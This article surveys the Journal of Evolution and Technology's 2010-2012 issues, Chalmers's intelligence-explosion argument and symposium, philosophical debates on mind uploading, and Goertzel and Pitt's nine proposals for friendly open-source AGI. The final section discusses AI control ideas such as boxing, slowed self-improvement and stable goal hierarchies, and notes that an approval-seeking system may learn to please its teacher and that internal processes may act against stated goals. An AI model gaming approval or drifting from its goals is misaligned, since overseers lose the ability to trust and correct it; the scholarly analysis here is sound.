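# The Journal of Evolution and Technology, 2010 to 2012

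## The journal, its three issues and the parallel singularity debate

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* was a peer-reviewed, open-access online journal about the future of the human species and what might come after it. It still exists under another name. Between January 2010 and June 2012 its editors published 30 items in three issues, most of them on Nietzsche and the posthuman, human enhancement, or minds in machines. In the same years the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a long debate on whether machines will far surpass human intelligence. The debate covered several of the same questions as the three issues, but almost no one contributed to both.

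Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Campbell and Walker (2005), introducing one of the journal's earlier special issues, described it more boldly as using technology to remake human nature. A posthuman would be a being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. Radical enhancement means raising human capacities far beyond present levels. Mind uploading would move a person's mind from the brain to a computer, by scanning the brain or replacing it part by part. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces all the relevant workings of a particular brain.

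The singularity is the period of rapid and profound change that some people expect from accelerating technology, particularly from an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same, so that intelligence soon far exceeds the human level. The statistician I. J. Good described the process in 1965. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983.

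### The journal and its editors

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the journal in early 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, under the World Transhumanist Association. Its editor announced a new name, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, in a message of 19 July 2001 (Walker 2001, *Journal of Evolution and Technology*), and an old contents page bears that name above a 2003 copyright line. A new think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), took over the journal in November 2004. The journal's official *Journal History* wrongly dates the name change to this takeover. Papers still came out under the 2001 name in late 2019, and the journal has since become the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*.

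Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and legal scholar, became editor-in-chief in January 2008 and edited all three issues. In *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology*, Blackford (2014) lists Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Mark Walker and the bioethicist James Hughes as his predecessors. Walker has since returned to the post. The journal's reputation rested largely on early papers, especially Hans Moravec's 1998 paper on when computer hardware would match the human brain, Hanson's 1998 paper on explosive economic growth and Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks.

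The journal's stated mission was to publish scholarly work on subjects that many mainstream journals "shun as too speculative, radical, or interdisciplinary". Its official history gives an acceptance rate of roughly 20%. This is the journal's own figure for its whole life, so the rate for any one issue may have been different, but it is consistent with Blackford's statement in IEET's *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (2008) that most submissions failed to reach the required standard. Authors did not need a university post. Critics of transhumanism were welcome too, although Blackford added that the journal would never cater for the audience of a "technophobic" magazine such as *The New Atlantis*. The welcome seems to have been sincere, since Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who argues against radical enhancement, has an article in two of the three issues.

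Blackford opened each issue before it was full, usually with an editorial, and added articles as they became ready, which matters for anyone who cites the journal. In *Editorial*, Blackford (2010) wrote that the issue would take its final shape over the next few months. In a 2015 editorial, he put the usual gap between acceptance and publication at a week or two. Refereeing was the slow part, because the journal's range of subjects required experts from many fields. By then the backlog was so large that he closed the journal to submissions for the rest of the year.

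### Three issues, thirty items

Issue 21(1), "Nietzsche and European Posthumanisms", grew out of a March 2009 article in the journal by the Nietzsche scholar Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who argued that Nietzsche's overhuman and the transhumanists' posthuman have significant similarities. Blackford's *JET - call for papers* (2009) invited responses that June. The issue's ten items appeared between January and July 2010: an editorial, three short peer commentaries by Max More, Michael Hauskeller and Bill Hibbard, three full articles, and three reviews, two of them of the film *Inception*. Blackford (2010), in *New Issue of JET Now Available*, declared the issue complete on 28 August.

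Issue 21(2) had no theme. Its eight items appeared from October to December 2010. Sorgner's 19-page reply to the earlier issue followed the editorial. Edgar Dahl wrote on sex selection and Daniel McIntosh on security between states in a high-tech world. Agar summarised his book *Humanity's End*, which Jamie Bronstein reviewed in the same issue.

Issue 22(1) appeared as "Minds and Machines", though its original title was longer. ISPR's *Call* (2011), a copy of the call for papers posted on a research society's news site, announced a special issue on "Expanding Human Boundaries", with Blackford and the bioethicist Linda MacDonald Glenn as guest editors. They wanted around ten papers of 4,000 to 12,000 words on drugs and gene therapies for the brain, on implants, and on "mind-children", meaning machines with at least human-level minds. Each submission would ideally get two reviews. They set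 a deadline of June 2011 and expected to publish in November.

The issue has eleven papers and an editorial. Ten of these twelve items date from November and December 2011. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's paper on open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI) followed in February 2012, and Matthew Lucas's paper on neuroprosthetics for children in June. AGI is an AI system with the broad competence of a human mind, rather than skill at one task. Glenn's afterword arrived in May 2013, and Blackford's blog post *JET news* (2013) marked the end of the issue that July.

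The contents page of the Journal of Evolution and Technology allows a rough count by subject, leaving out the late afterword:

| Subject | Items | Share of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement, life extension and neurotechnology | 8 | 27% |
| Nietzsche and philosophical posthumanism | 6 | 20% |
| Book and film reviews | 6 | 20% |
| Mind uploading | 3 | 10% |
| Editorials | 3 | 10% |
| Other articles | 3 | 10% |
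| AI safety | 1 | 3% |

Some papers fit more than one category. Ilia Stambler's history of life extension, for instance, could also go under "other", with the papers on sex selection, security and the metaphysics of augmented reality. But sorting the papers differently would not change the counts for the smallest categories much. Uploading and AI safety, the subjects closest to the singularity debate, account for four papers, all in 22(1).

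### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

The other debate began with David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. He spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and developed his ideas into an article, *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010, volume 17, pages 7 to 65). He regretted that academics had mostly ignored the subject, perhaps because it seemed speculative. He set out his case as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument went wrong.

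He writes "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for something at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after that.

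Chalmers concluded in 2010 that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualified each step of the argument with "absent defeaters" and deliberately kept the timing loose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. This timing is much less demanding than that of the forecasts then in circulation, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one-half.

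Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of law-governed parts, that people will before long be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaves roughly as the brain does would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it much faster. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a system could copy a brain's behaviour and still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. To Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who denied that computation could match human thought, he replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer. He does not rule out that nonphysical processes help to drive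 behaviour, but he sees little evidence that they do.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce genius babies. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. This is awkward for his argument because emulation is also his best support for the first premise. He answers that emulated brains on fast hardware, or just what researchers learn from them, would speed the search for an extendible method, such as machine learning or artificial evolution. That is plausible, but it is a further empirical assumption that is easy to miss in the three-line version of the argument.

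The third premise is a stricter form of Good's idea. If the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount δ, and every system in the line can design a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then the line eventually surpasses any given level of intelligence. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

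If δ is a ratio and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started, however long the process runs.

Chalmers defends the thesis only briefly, arguing that small differences in design ability among people seem to make huge differences to what they design, with Alan Turing and the computer as his example. The example is suggestive evidence about one gap at one level of ability, but it is very little evidence about the twentieth step of an intelligence explosion. As a fallback, Chalmers argues that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

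For readers who doubt that "intelligence" names one measurable thing, Chalmers restates the argument without it. He uses any capacity G, such as programming skill, for which more G brings proportionately more ability to create systems with G. If people can build systems with more G than they have, G will explode, and so will any other capacity that rises with G. The importance of the explosion then depends on what rises with G, and Chalmers finds it easier to believe that scientific ability does than that happiness does.

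Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a loss of interest, and a ban. Chalmers deliberately made the definition narrower than "anything that could prevent a singularity" because the broader version would make the conclusion close to trivial. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, since people or the AI+ systems themselves might choose not to continue. He also reported a discussion at the West Point military academy, where the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI+ because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

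### The symposium of 2012

Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that the symposium began at a party after Chalmers lectured on the singularity at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, when he and Chalmers agreed that the subject suited a special issue. Uziel Awret became guest editor, and invited and submitted commentaries filled two issues, numbers 1–2 and 7–8 of volume 19. The collected edition, Chalmers (2016), *The singularity*, contains all 26 commentaries, by 28 authors. Among them are the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Barry Dainton, Jesse Prinz and Susan Schneider, the AI researchers Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Drew McDermott and Roman Yampolskiy, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the physicist Frank Tipler, along with Kurzweil, Hanson and Bostrom.

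Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), sorted the papers by attitude. About four wholeheartedly expected a singularity, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven were thoroughly sceptical. The remaining paper, by Richard Brown, is about consciousness. The contributors had accepted an invitation or chosen to submit, so their views are not a representative sample of academic opinion.

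Chalmers set out his argument in numbered premises, but by his count only three of the seven firm sceptics, Selmer Bringsjord, McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky, engaged his arguments in detail. Bringsjord held that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher computational class, so the progression to AI++ must fail. Chalmers answered that AI++ need not belong to a higher class. He argued that if human brains are no more than ordinary computers in this sense, then mice and Einstein fall within the same class, and there is no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it.

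Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised a subtler problem with the argument from evolution. Intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced them, even if it produces intelligence almost nowhere in the universe, so the human case may not show how hard intelligence is to produce. They partly defended the argument with evidence such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses. Chalmers nevertheless gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the first premise, which makes the gap between emulation and extendible methods more important than it was in 2010.

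McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his own definitions require each gain to be at least δ. He is right about the definitions, but they don't settle whether gains of that size will continue, which depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on that thesis and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. Awret's summary, however, credits the AI researcher Igor Aleksander with suggesting that design capacity may show diminishing returns. Chalmers also passed on a good test case from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, who asked why there has been no "teaching explosion" if teachers can teach better teachers. He conceded that proportionality may well fail for teaching and that the comparison is worth thinking about.

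In the symposium, every author responded to the same article by Chalmers, who then replied to them. The papers in "Minds and Machines" shared only a theme. Their authors submitted them separately to referees, and nobody had the job of comparing Agar's warning against uploading with Walker's paper on uploading and identity, or of asking whether both could be right. The authors could, however, take up subjects that Chalmers had barely touched, such as memory enhancement or implants for children. Blackford knew the symposium format, because the Nietzsche exchange had also consisted of an article, commentaries and the author's reply.

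Only Goertzel wrote for both the three issues and the symposium, where he proposed an "AI Nanny" to delay the singularity. The two groups of contributors overlap more over a longer period. Bostrom and Hanson had edited and written for Blackford's journal, and the symposium authors Eric Steinhart, Joseph Corabi and Yampolskiy contributed to it in other years. Blackford later edited *Intelligence Unbound* with Damien Broderick, another symposium author. The uploading part of Chalmers's article reappeared in that book as Chalmers (2014), *Mind Uploading*.

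## Mind uploading: would the copy think, and would it be you?

Three papers in issue 22(1) are about mind uploading. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, lists three things that anyone who believes in uploading has to accept:

1. Computers can support the properties that matter to being a person, such as thought and consciousness.
2. It is possible to capture the information needed to emulate those properties in a particular human being.
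3. The person survives the process.

Someone can accept one of these conditions and reject another. A dualist could allow that computers might have souls but deny that a brain scan would pick up anyone's soul. Walker argues only for the third condition and assumes the other two. Nicholas Agar's paper depends on doubts about the first, and Corry Shores's is mostly about the second, so the three authors disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2014 book *Intelligence Unbound*, which reprinted Chalmers on uploading, also has chapters by Walker and Agar. Agar's is *On the Prudential Irrationality of Mind Uploading*.

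### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that uploading would be irrational even for someone who is fairly confident that it works. He is responding to Ray Kurzweil, who accepts strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer could really think and be conscious. Agar uses "uploading" to mean either copying a whole mind into a computer at once or the decisive step in a gradual replacement, when electronics take over from neurons as the main basis of a person's psychology.

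The doubt comes from John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines sitting in a locked room, using a rule book written in English to choose which Chinese characters to hand out in response to the ones people hand in. To a Chinese speaker outside, his answers look like a native speaker's. But Searle understands no Chinese, and he argues that the room doesn't either. A computer also manipulates symbols by rules, so on this view no program is enough for understanding. An upload would then talk exactly like the original person but have no experiences.

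Agar does not defend Searle's argument, and he suspects that many philosophers of mind are hostile to it. He claims only that reasonable people disagree about it, and that a prudent person should therefore give Searle a real chance of being right. His example is 20%. He then sets out the choice on the model of Pascal's wager about belief in God. The values b, c and 0 are additions to his table:

| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
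|---|---|---|
| Refuse to upload | A: you live, with the enhancements a biological brain allows (b) | B: you live, with the same enhancements (b) |
| Upload and destroy the brain | C: you live, with far greater enhancements (c) | D: you are dead (0) |

Agar never calculates the expected values. If there is a 20% chance that Searle is right, uploading is worth 0.8c on average and refusing is worth b. Uploading is then the better choice if c is more than 1.25b, meaning that a successful upload's life would be more than a quarter better than the alternative. At a 5% chance, it would have to be only about 5% better, and at 1%, about 1%.

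So a 20% doubt can't make uploading irrational by itself. Agar also needs b to be large and c to be not much larger, and he argues for both. (One of his headings swaps the letters A and C. What he means is that C is not much better than A, and may be worse.)

To show that b is large, Agar relies on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new therapies add more than a year to people's life expectancy every year. He needs this to happen before uploading becomes possible, though not necessarily when de Grey predicts. He expects it to come first because uploading would require a completed neuroscience and a way to convert everything relevant in the brain into computation. People who could upload would then already have very long, healthy lives to lose.

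To support the second claim, Agar compares a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both have an expected return of $100,000, but most people prefer the first because the larger prize is not a hundred times better *for them*. He thinks modest enhancement would likewise satisfy most of the desires people actually have, such as living longer, avoiding disease and learning languages easily.

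The lottery is an imperfect comparison, since the odds of its two tickets differ by a factor of 100, while the odds of surviving in the wager differ only by a factor of 1.25. A better defence of the same claim is that b and c both measure the value of a whole life compared with death, and b may already be a thousand good years. It would be hard for extra intelligence to make that a quarter better. Agar also suggests that c could be lower than b, because a radically enhanced parent might stop caring about their children. If c is lower, uploading is a bad choice even for someone who is certain to survive it, so the choice no longer depends on whether Searle is right.

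The wager's result is very different for someone who is dying. If b is a hundredth of c, uploading is the better bet unless the chance that Searle is right exceeds 99%. Agar concedes that uploading could be rational for some terminally ill people, and thanks Walker for the point, but replies that rejuvenation therapies will probably come first, so few candidates will be in this position. John Danaher was puzzled by this reply in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The patient's choice depends on whether the therapies exist at the time, not on which technology people once expected first.

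The wager also does not apply when a mind is copied without destroying the brain, because nobody risks death. Agar still opposes such copying because he expects no stable social compact between people whose powers are more or less fixed and uploads whose powers grow exponentially. This objection applies whether or not the uploads are conscious.

### Levy's criticism and Agar's reply

In *Searle's Wager*, Levy (2011) objected that a rule against any action that might entail death cannot guide anyone, because it forbids too many actions. Crossing the road might entail death, and so might the brain implants that Agar accepts, as Danaher notes of the implants in a post on the IEET site. Levy also thought uploading was less likely to mean death than Agar recognised.

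Agar had invited the first objection by writing that room for rational disagreement "is all that the Wager requires", though in the next paragraph he says that, with no infinite reward at stake, the probabilities have to be estimated. Agar (2012) replied to Levy in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading*. By Danaher's account, he conceded that the risk must pass some reasonable threshold. He argued that it does, because people should take seriously the views of equally well-informed opponents. He imagines a bet that pays a little money if your core philosophical beliefs are true and kills you if they are false. Agar is confident that physicalism is true but would not take the bet. Danaher objects that this only restates the wager. It also makes the prize small, which is what Levy disputes.

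Serious doubt that computers can be conscious is still respectable. In his prize-winning 2025 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that the evidence does not justify taking either side.

Levy's other objection is more damaging. As Danaher explains in an earlier post for IEET, Agar judges the benefits of uploading from the standpoint of present people and the risks from the standpoint of their enhanced descendants. A million pounds means less to a multimillionaire, and likewise someone who has had modest enhancements for centuries may badly want more. Agar anticipates this in his paper and answers that we cannot adopt the standpoint of the superintelligent before deciding. But the enhanced descendants will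 be the ones deciding, so c depends on their values. In his reply, Agar adds that a vastly expanded intellect might lose its individuality, which is a reason to doubt that c is high from any standpoint.

### Chalmers on gradual replacement

Chalmers offers an argument that would reduce the 20%. Suppose surgeons replace a brain one neuron at a time with circuits that have the same inputs and outputs, so the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade or remain throughout. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron, or even part of one, would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, people would lose much of their experience, perhaps all colour or all sound, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both so implausible that he concludes consciousness would remain.

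Agar takes the fading case seriously and compares it to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name, except that this patient never notices the assistant. The two philosophers therefore differ over whether someone could be that wrong about their own mind. Chalmers has the stronger argument if the patient still has ordinary beliefs about their experience. A follower of Searle can reply that these beliefs fade along with everything else, so nobody is left to be mistaken.

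Chalmers also predicts that meeting partly uploaded friends would convince most people. It probably would, but Searle also expects such friends to behave convincingly, so this would not be evidence against him. The whole argument also depends on circuits being able to copy what neurons do, which is part of Walker's second condition.

### What a scan would have to capture

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, treats brain emulation as a possible experiment in philosophy. He starts from the 2008 "roadmap" by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who proposed to record the brain's low-level parts and the rules by which they change, from which the rest of the brain's activity would follow. Shores compares this to modelling a swarm by modelling one gnat and running thousands of copies. He thinks we could learn about three things from whether such a project succeeds or fails.

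The first is emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack. If emulations kept failing despite ample computing power, Shores would take that as support for Todd Feinberg, who denies that the mind forms a higher level above the neurons. Programmers might then need to understand the whole brain before they could model its parts. But the failures would be weak evidence, because missing data would also cause them. The interdependence of neurons also doesn't rule out a bottom-up model, because such a model calculates their interactions at every step.

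Shores's second test concerns analog computation, which uses continuous quantities where digital computation uses separate steps. The timing of nerve impulses and the strengths of connections both vary continuously. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that noise blurs every analog signal, so a digital model with steps finer than the noise loses nothing. Shores answers with an "argument *for* noise", which holds that random continuous variation helps neural networks explore new configurations and learn. That is a good reason to put noise in an emulation, but it doesn't show that digitally generated noise would fail. Shores says only that it "might be inadequate".

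Shores's third test is whether the brain's noise is too wild to copy. He cites findings that it resembles what Benoit Mandelbrot called wild randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve allows and each event affects later ones. If so, even a perfect copy would drift from its original, perhaps a long way, and Shores suggests that trying to copy a person might create someone else.

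An original and a copy would probably drift apart, but that doesn't show which of them, if either, continues the earlier person. If the same person could live twice from yesterday morning onward, noise would make those two lives diverge as well, and neither would be an impostor.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at a chosen level of detail, and call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably produce a false one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

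Since 2008, researchers have mapped every connection in several adult fruit fly brains. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030.

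An emulation needs more than a map. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Data on both structure and function from the same individual are very rare, and nobody can reliably infer what a neuron does from its connections. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider it an open question which biological details matter, so Walker's second condition remains unsettled even in principle.

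In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a 139,255-neuron model of a fly's brain walking and grooming in a simulated body. The model cannot change its connections, so it cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). That is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to survive by uploading, since memory is central to most accounts of what would survive. A Stanford project now aims to build a digital twin of the human brain from data to be gathered over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility.

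### Would the person survive?

Even if the scan works and the upload is conscious, it might be someone new. Walker approaches this problem through his equivalency thesis: if a person can survive a move from one human body to another, they can also survive a move to a silicon one. This is reasonable given his assumption that computers can support everything that matters, and it lets him use the existing literature on Derek Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars.

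Most of the students and friends Walker asked would not step into the teletransporter. They seem to accept somaticism, the view that a person survives only if their body does. Walker offers two cases against it.

In the first, you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours. It will destroy many of your memories and dull your intelligence. Aliens can make an exact replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one body can live. Walker reports that most people he asked would choose the replica. To exclude unselfish motives, he stipulates that you care only about yourself and would rather live with the stroke than die. He argues that choosing the replica then makes sense only if you expect to survive as the replica. But it is hard to know whether the people he asked set aside their concern for their families, and Walker admits that some somaticists will not be persuaded.

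In the second case, scientists discover that alien machines have been replacing everyone's body with a replica every night, to protect people from radiation. A somaticist must conclude that nobody is more than a day old. Walker thinks most people would carry on as before, keeping their children and their driving licences. On this account, people are reluctant to use teletransporters because they fear the unknown. But people would have strong practical reasons to carry on whether or not they were the same people as the day before, so their behaviour is only modest evidence against somaticism.

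Duplication is the harder problem, because a thousand uploads made from one scan would be distinct from each other and so could not all be the same individual. Walker answers by distinguishing types from tokens. A page may contain twenty tokens of the word "the", but they all belong to one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but people still read the same play. Walker says that destructive uploading likewise ends the token person while the type continues, whether in one copy or a thousand. He thinks type and token identity both matter, which explains why people might refuse the teletransporter to save three weeks of travel but accept a replica to avoid a stroke.

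He also argues that anyone who rejects branching must either be a somaticist in disguise or pick one copy arbitrarily. He overlooks a third position, that a person survives as a replica when there is exactly one and not when there are several. A somaticist would deny survival in both cases. The problem with this third position, as Chalmers points out, is that your survival would depend on what happens to someone else.

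Patrick Hopkins objected that identity means being one and the same thing, which takes more than exact similarity. Walker replies that exact similarity may be all we want in cases such as the stroke. Chalmers's example of a perfect twin counts against that reply. The twin has the same organisation and conscious states as you, and so belongs to your type. If someone kills you and spares the twin, the twin's survival may be some consolation, but from a selfish point of view your death looks much like ordinary death.

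Philosophers disagree on the answer. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that teletransportation is survival, and 31% towards the view that it is death. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to try it. He is more confident about gradual replacement, because a continuous stream of consciousness would connect the original person to the resulting one. Wiley and Koene (2016) reject this preference for gradual replacement in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*.

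Walker's answer can be added to Agar's calculation. If someone values survival as a type half as much as ordinary survival, and gives Searle a 20% chance of being right, uploading is worth 0.4c, so c must exceed 2.5b for uploading to be the better choice. Walker thinks backups, new senses and vastly greater intelligence could justify the loss of the token, but he leaves open whether these are benefits, which Agar disputes. For the stroke patient, as for Agar's patient with terminal cancer, b is so low that halving the value of survival hardly affects the answer.

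## Nine proposals for making artificial general intelligence friendly

The only paper on AI safety in the three issues is Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They argue that nobody can guarantee that a mind far more capable than ours will treat us well, but that its designers can improve the odds. Most of their examples come from OpenCog, their own project to build AGI, whose code anyone may read, copy and change.

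"Friendly AI" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and had discussed AGI designs whose friendliness someone could prove, either mathematically or by very tight verbal argument. Goertzel and Pitt give three reasons for doubting that this will work:

1. The proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.
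2. It would need a formal definition of friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality.
3. If the proof depended on the AGI's surroundings, it would also need a formal model of the physical world, and physics still has no complete and consistent theory.

These are good reasons to doubt a complete proof, but weaker reasons to doubt proofs of narrower properties, such as a proof that a program never overwrites its stored goals. The second reason is also a problem for Goertzel and Pitt, because without a definition of friendliness it is hard to tell whether a proposal has made friendliness more likely. They concede that nobody can estimate how much their proposals would help.

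### Open development and the prospect of a ban

Goertzel and Pitt think open development is probably safer than closed, though they call their reasons qualitative. They distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. Outsiders can find flaws in public code that a closed team would miss. Secrecy is weak protection, because outsiders can seize a closed project by force and members can defect with what they know.

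The obvious danger of open-source AGI is that terrorists could copy the code and build something destructive. "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" acknowledges this, but answers that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because their members rarely have the skills to turn published research into working systems. The paper adds that nobody knows how much protection this gives. But a capable AGI might itself supply the missing skills, so terrorists who copied one might not need the engineers they would need to apply published research.

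The paper also argues that governments are very unlikely to ban AGI. It uses the phrase "AGI Sputnik moment" for an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is within reach. After such a moment, some countries might ban AGI, but others would continue developing it for the benefits, and the technology would advance faster than negotiations. Secret AGI research would also be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. A ban that many countries broke could be worse than none, since it would leave the field to "rogue nations" with less interest in ethics. The one exception the paper allows is that there might be time to agree on treaties if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment.

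Before a Sputnik moment, a government would find it hard to decide what to ban. Many of OpenCog's parts also work as narrow AI (AI for one kind of task), and a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on rigorous tests of progress towards AGI. To be safe, a government would have to restrict search engines, trading systems and military planning software.

This is a strong argument against a ban but a weak one against regulation, because regulators can require safety tests from every developer of powerful AI without deciding which of them is building AGI. Goertzel and Pitt treat the two together, giving the same reasons for thinking that governments are unlikely to stop AGI or slow it down.

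### Ethical education, goals and self-improvement

The nine proposals are to:

1. build AGI that can acquire every kind of ethical knowledge that people have
2. teach it ethics in stages
3. give it a stable hierarchy of goals
4. keep its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved
5. connect it to the "Global Brain", the network of people, computers and data that includes the Internet
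6. help people with opposed views to reach a consensus
7. create a community of AGIs that support and correct one another
8. advance AGI and the theory of its ethics together
9. develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

The first proposal matches each of six kinds of memory with a kind of ethical ability. Episodic memory, for example, lets someone judge a situation by comparing it with earlier ones, while procedural memory holds habits of doing right that a person may be unable to explain. Goertzel and Pitt think a mature mind needs all six. The second proposal is to teach these abilities in a sensible order, since a lecture on justice would mean little to a system that has not yet learned to share. They planned to have human players teach OpenCog's game characters, which would start with a bias towards seeking the teacher's approval. This is a practical way to begin, but a system that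 seeks approval may learn to please its teacher instead of learning what the teacher means.

The third proposal is to give an AGI explicit goals instead of following the human model, because people are often unethical and many abuse power when nobody can check them. Human empathy also grows out of a body and an infancy that an AGI would lack. Programmers would set one or more top goals, and the system would work out subgoals that serve them and spend a significant share of its activity, though not necessarily all of it, pursuing them. To make a top goal hard to remove, designers would embed it in a network of related concepts, which might still influence the system in much the same way if someone deleted the goal. One top goal should be to understand the others better, so that the system can balance goals that conflict.

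An explicit goal is easier to inspect than a human motive. But the authors grant that other processes inside the system might make it act against its stated goals. The goal of better understanding also works against stability, because a system that changes its mind about what "benefit humanity" means has in effect changed its goal. The proposal was largely untested. The top goals of OpenCog's game characters included keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and the authors say they did not choose even the social goals to promote friendliness.

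The fourth proposal concerns an AGI that can improve its own code and so might start an intelligence explosion. Goertzel and Pitt do not know whether the explosion could take days or would run into bottlenecks. They want the AGI to have a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AGIs as it changes itself, which they expect to slow the process and make sudden changes of direction less likely. This is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", which confines an AGI to a closed environment with little outside contact.

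Consultation would probably help at first, while people can still follow the changes, but much less once they can't, which is when the danger is greatest. A team that accepts slower progress may also lose to a faster rival. Goertzel and Pitt argue that this kind of rivalry would make a ban fail, but they don't consider how it would affect their own proposal.

### Extrapolated and blended volition

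An AGI with a stable goal hierarchy still needs good goals, and proposals five and six are about where to get them. An AGI could learn ethics from large numbers of people in online worlds, and its designers could use the Internet to gather people's values. As a precedent, the authors cite the New Zealand Police, who in 2007 invited the public to help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki. But the authors worry that people online mostly talk to those who agree with them, and only briefly, so they want tools for long, moderated discussions between people who disagree. Their model is a method that helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully, in which people with conflicting views explore possible futures together in detail.

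Yudkowsky had proposed a different source of goals in 2004. His Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Goertzel had answered with Coherent Aggregated Volition, a compact and consistent set of values close to those people actually hold.

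The paper's example is Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be nonviolent. CEV leaves out killing Martians because Bob himself aspires to nonviolence. Goertzel's version leaves it out because few people share the desire and it doesn't fit the rest of human values. If most people wanted to kill Martians but wished they didn't, CEV would still exclude the desire, while Goertzel's version might keep it.

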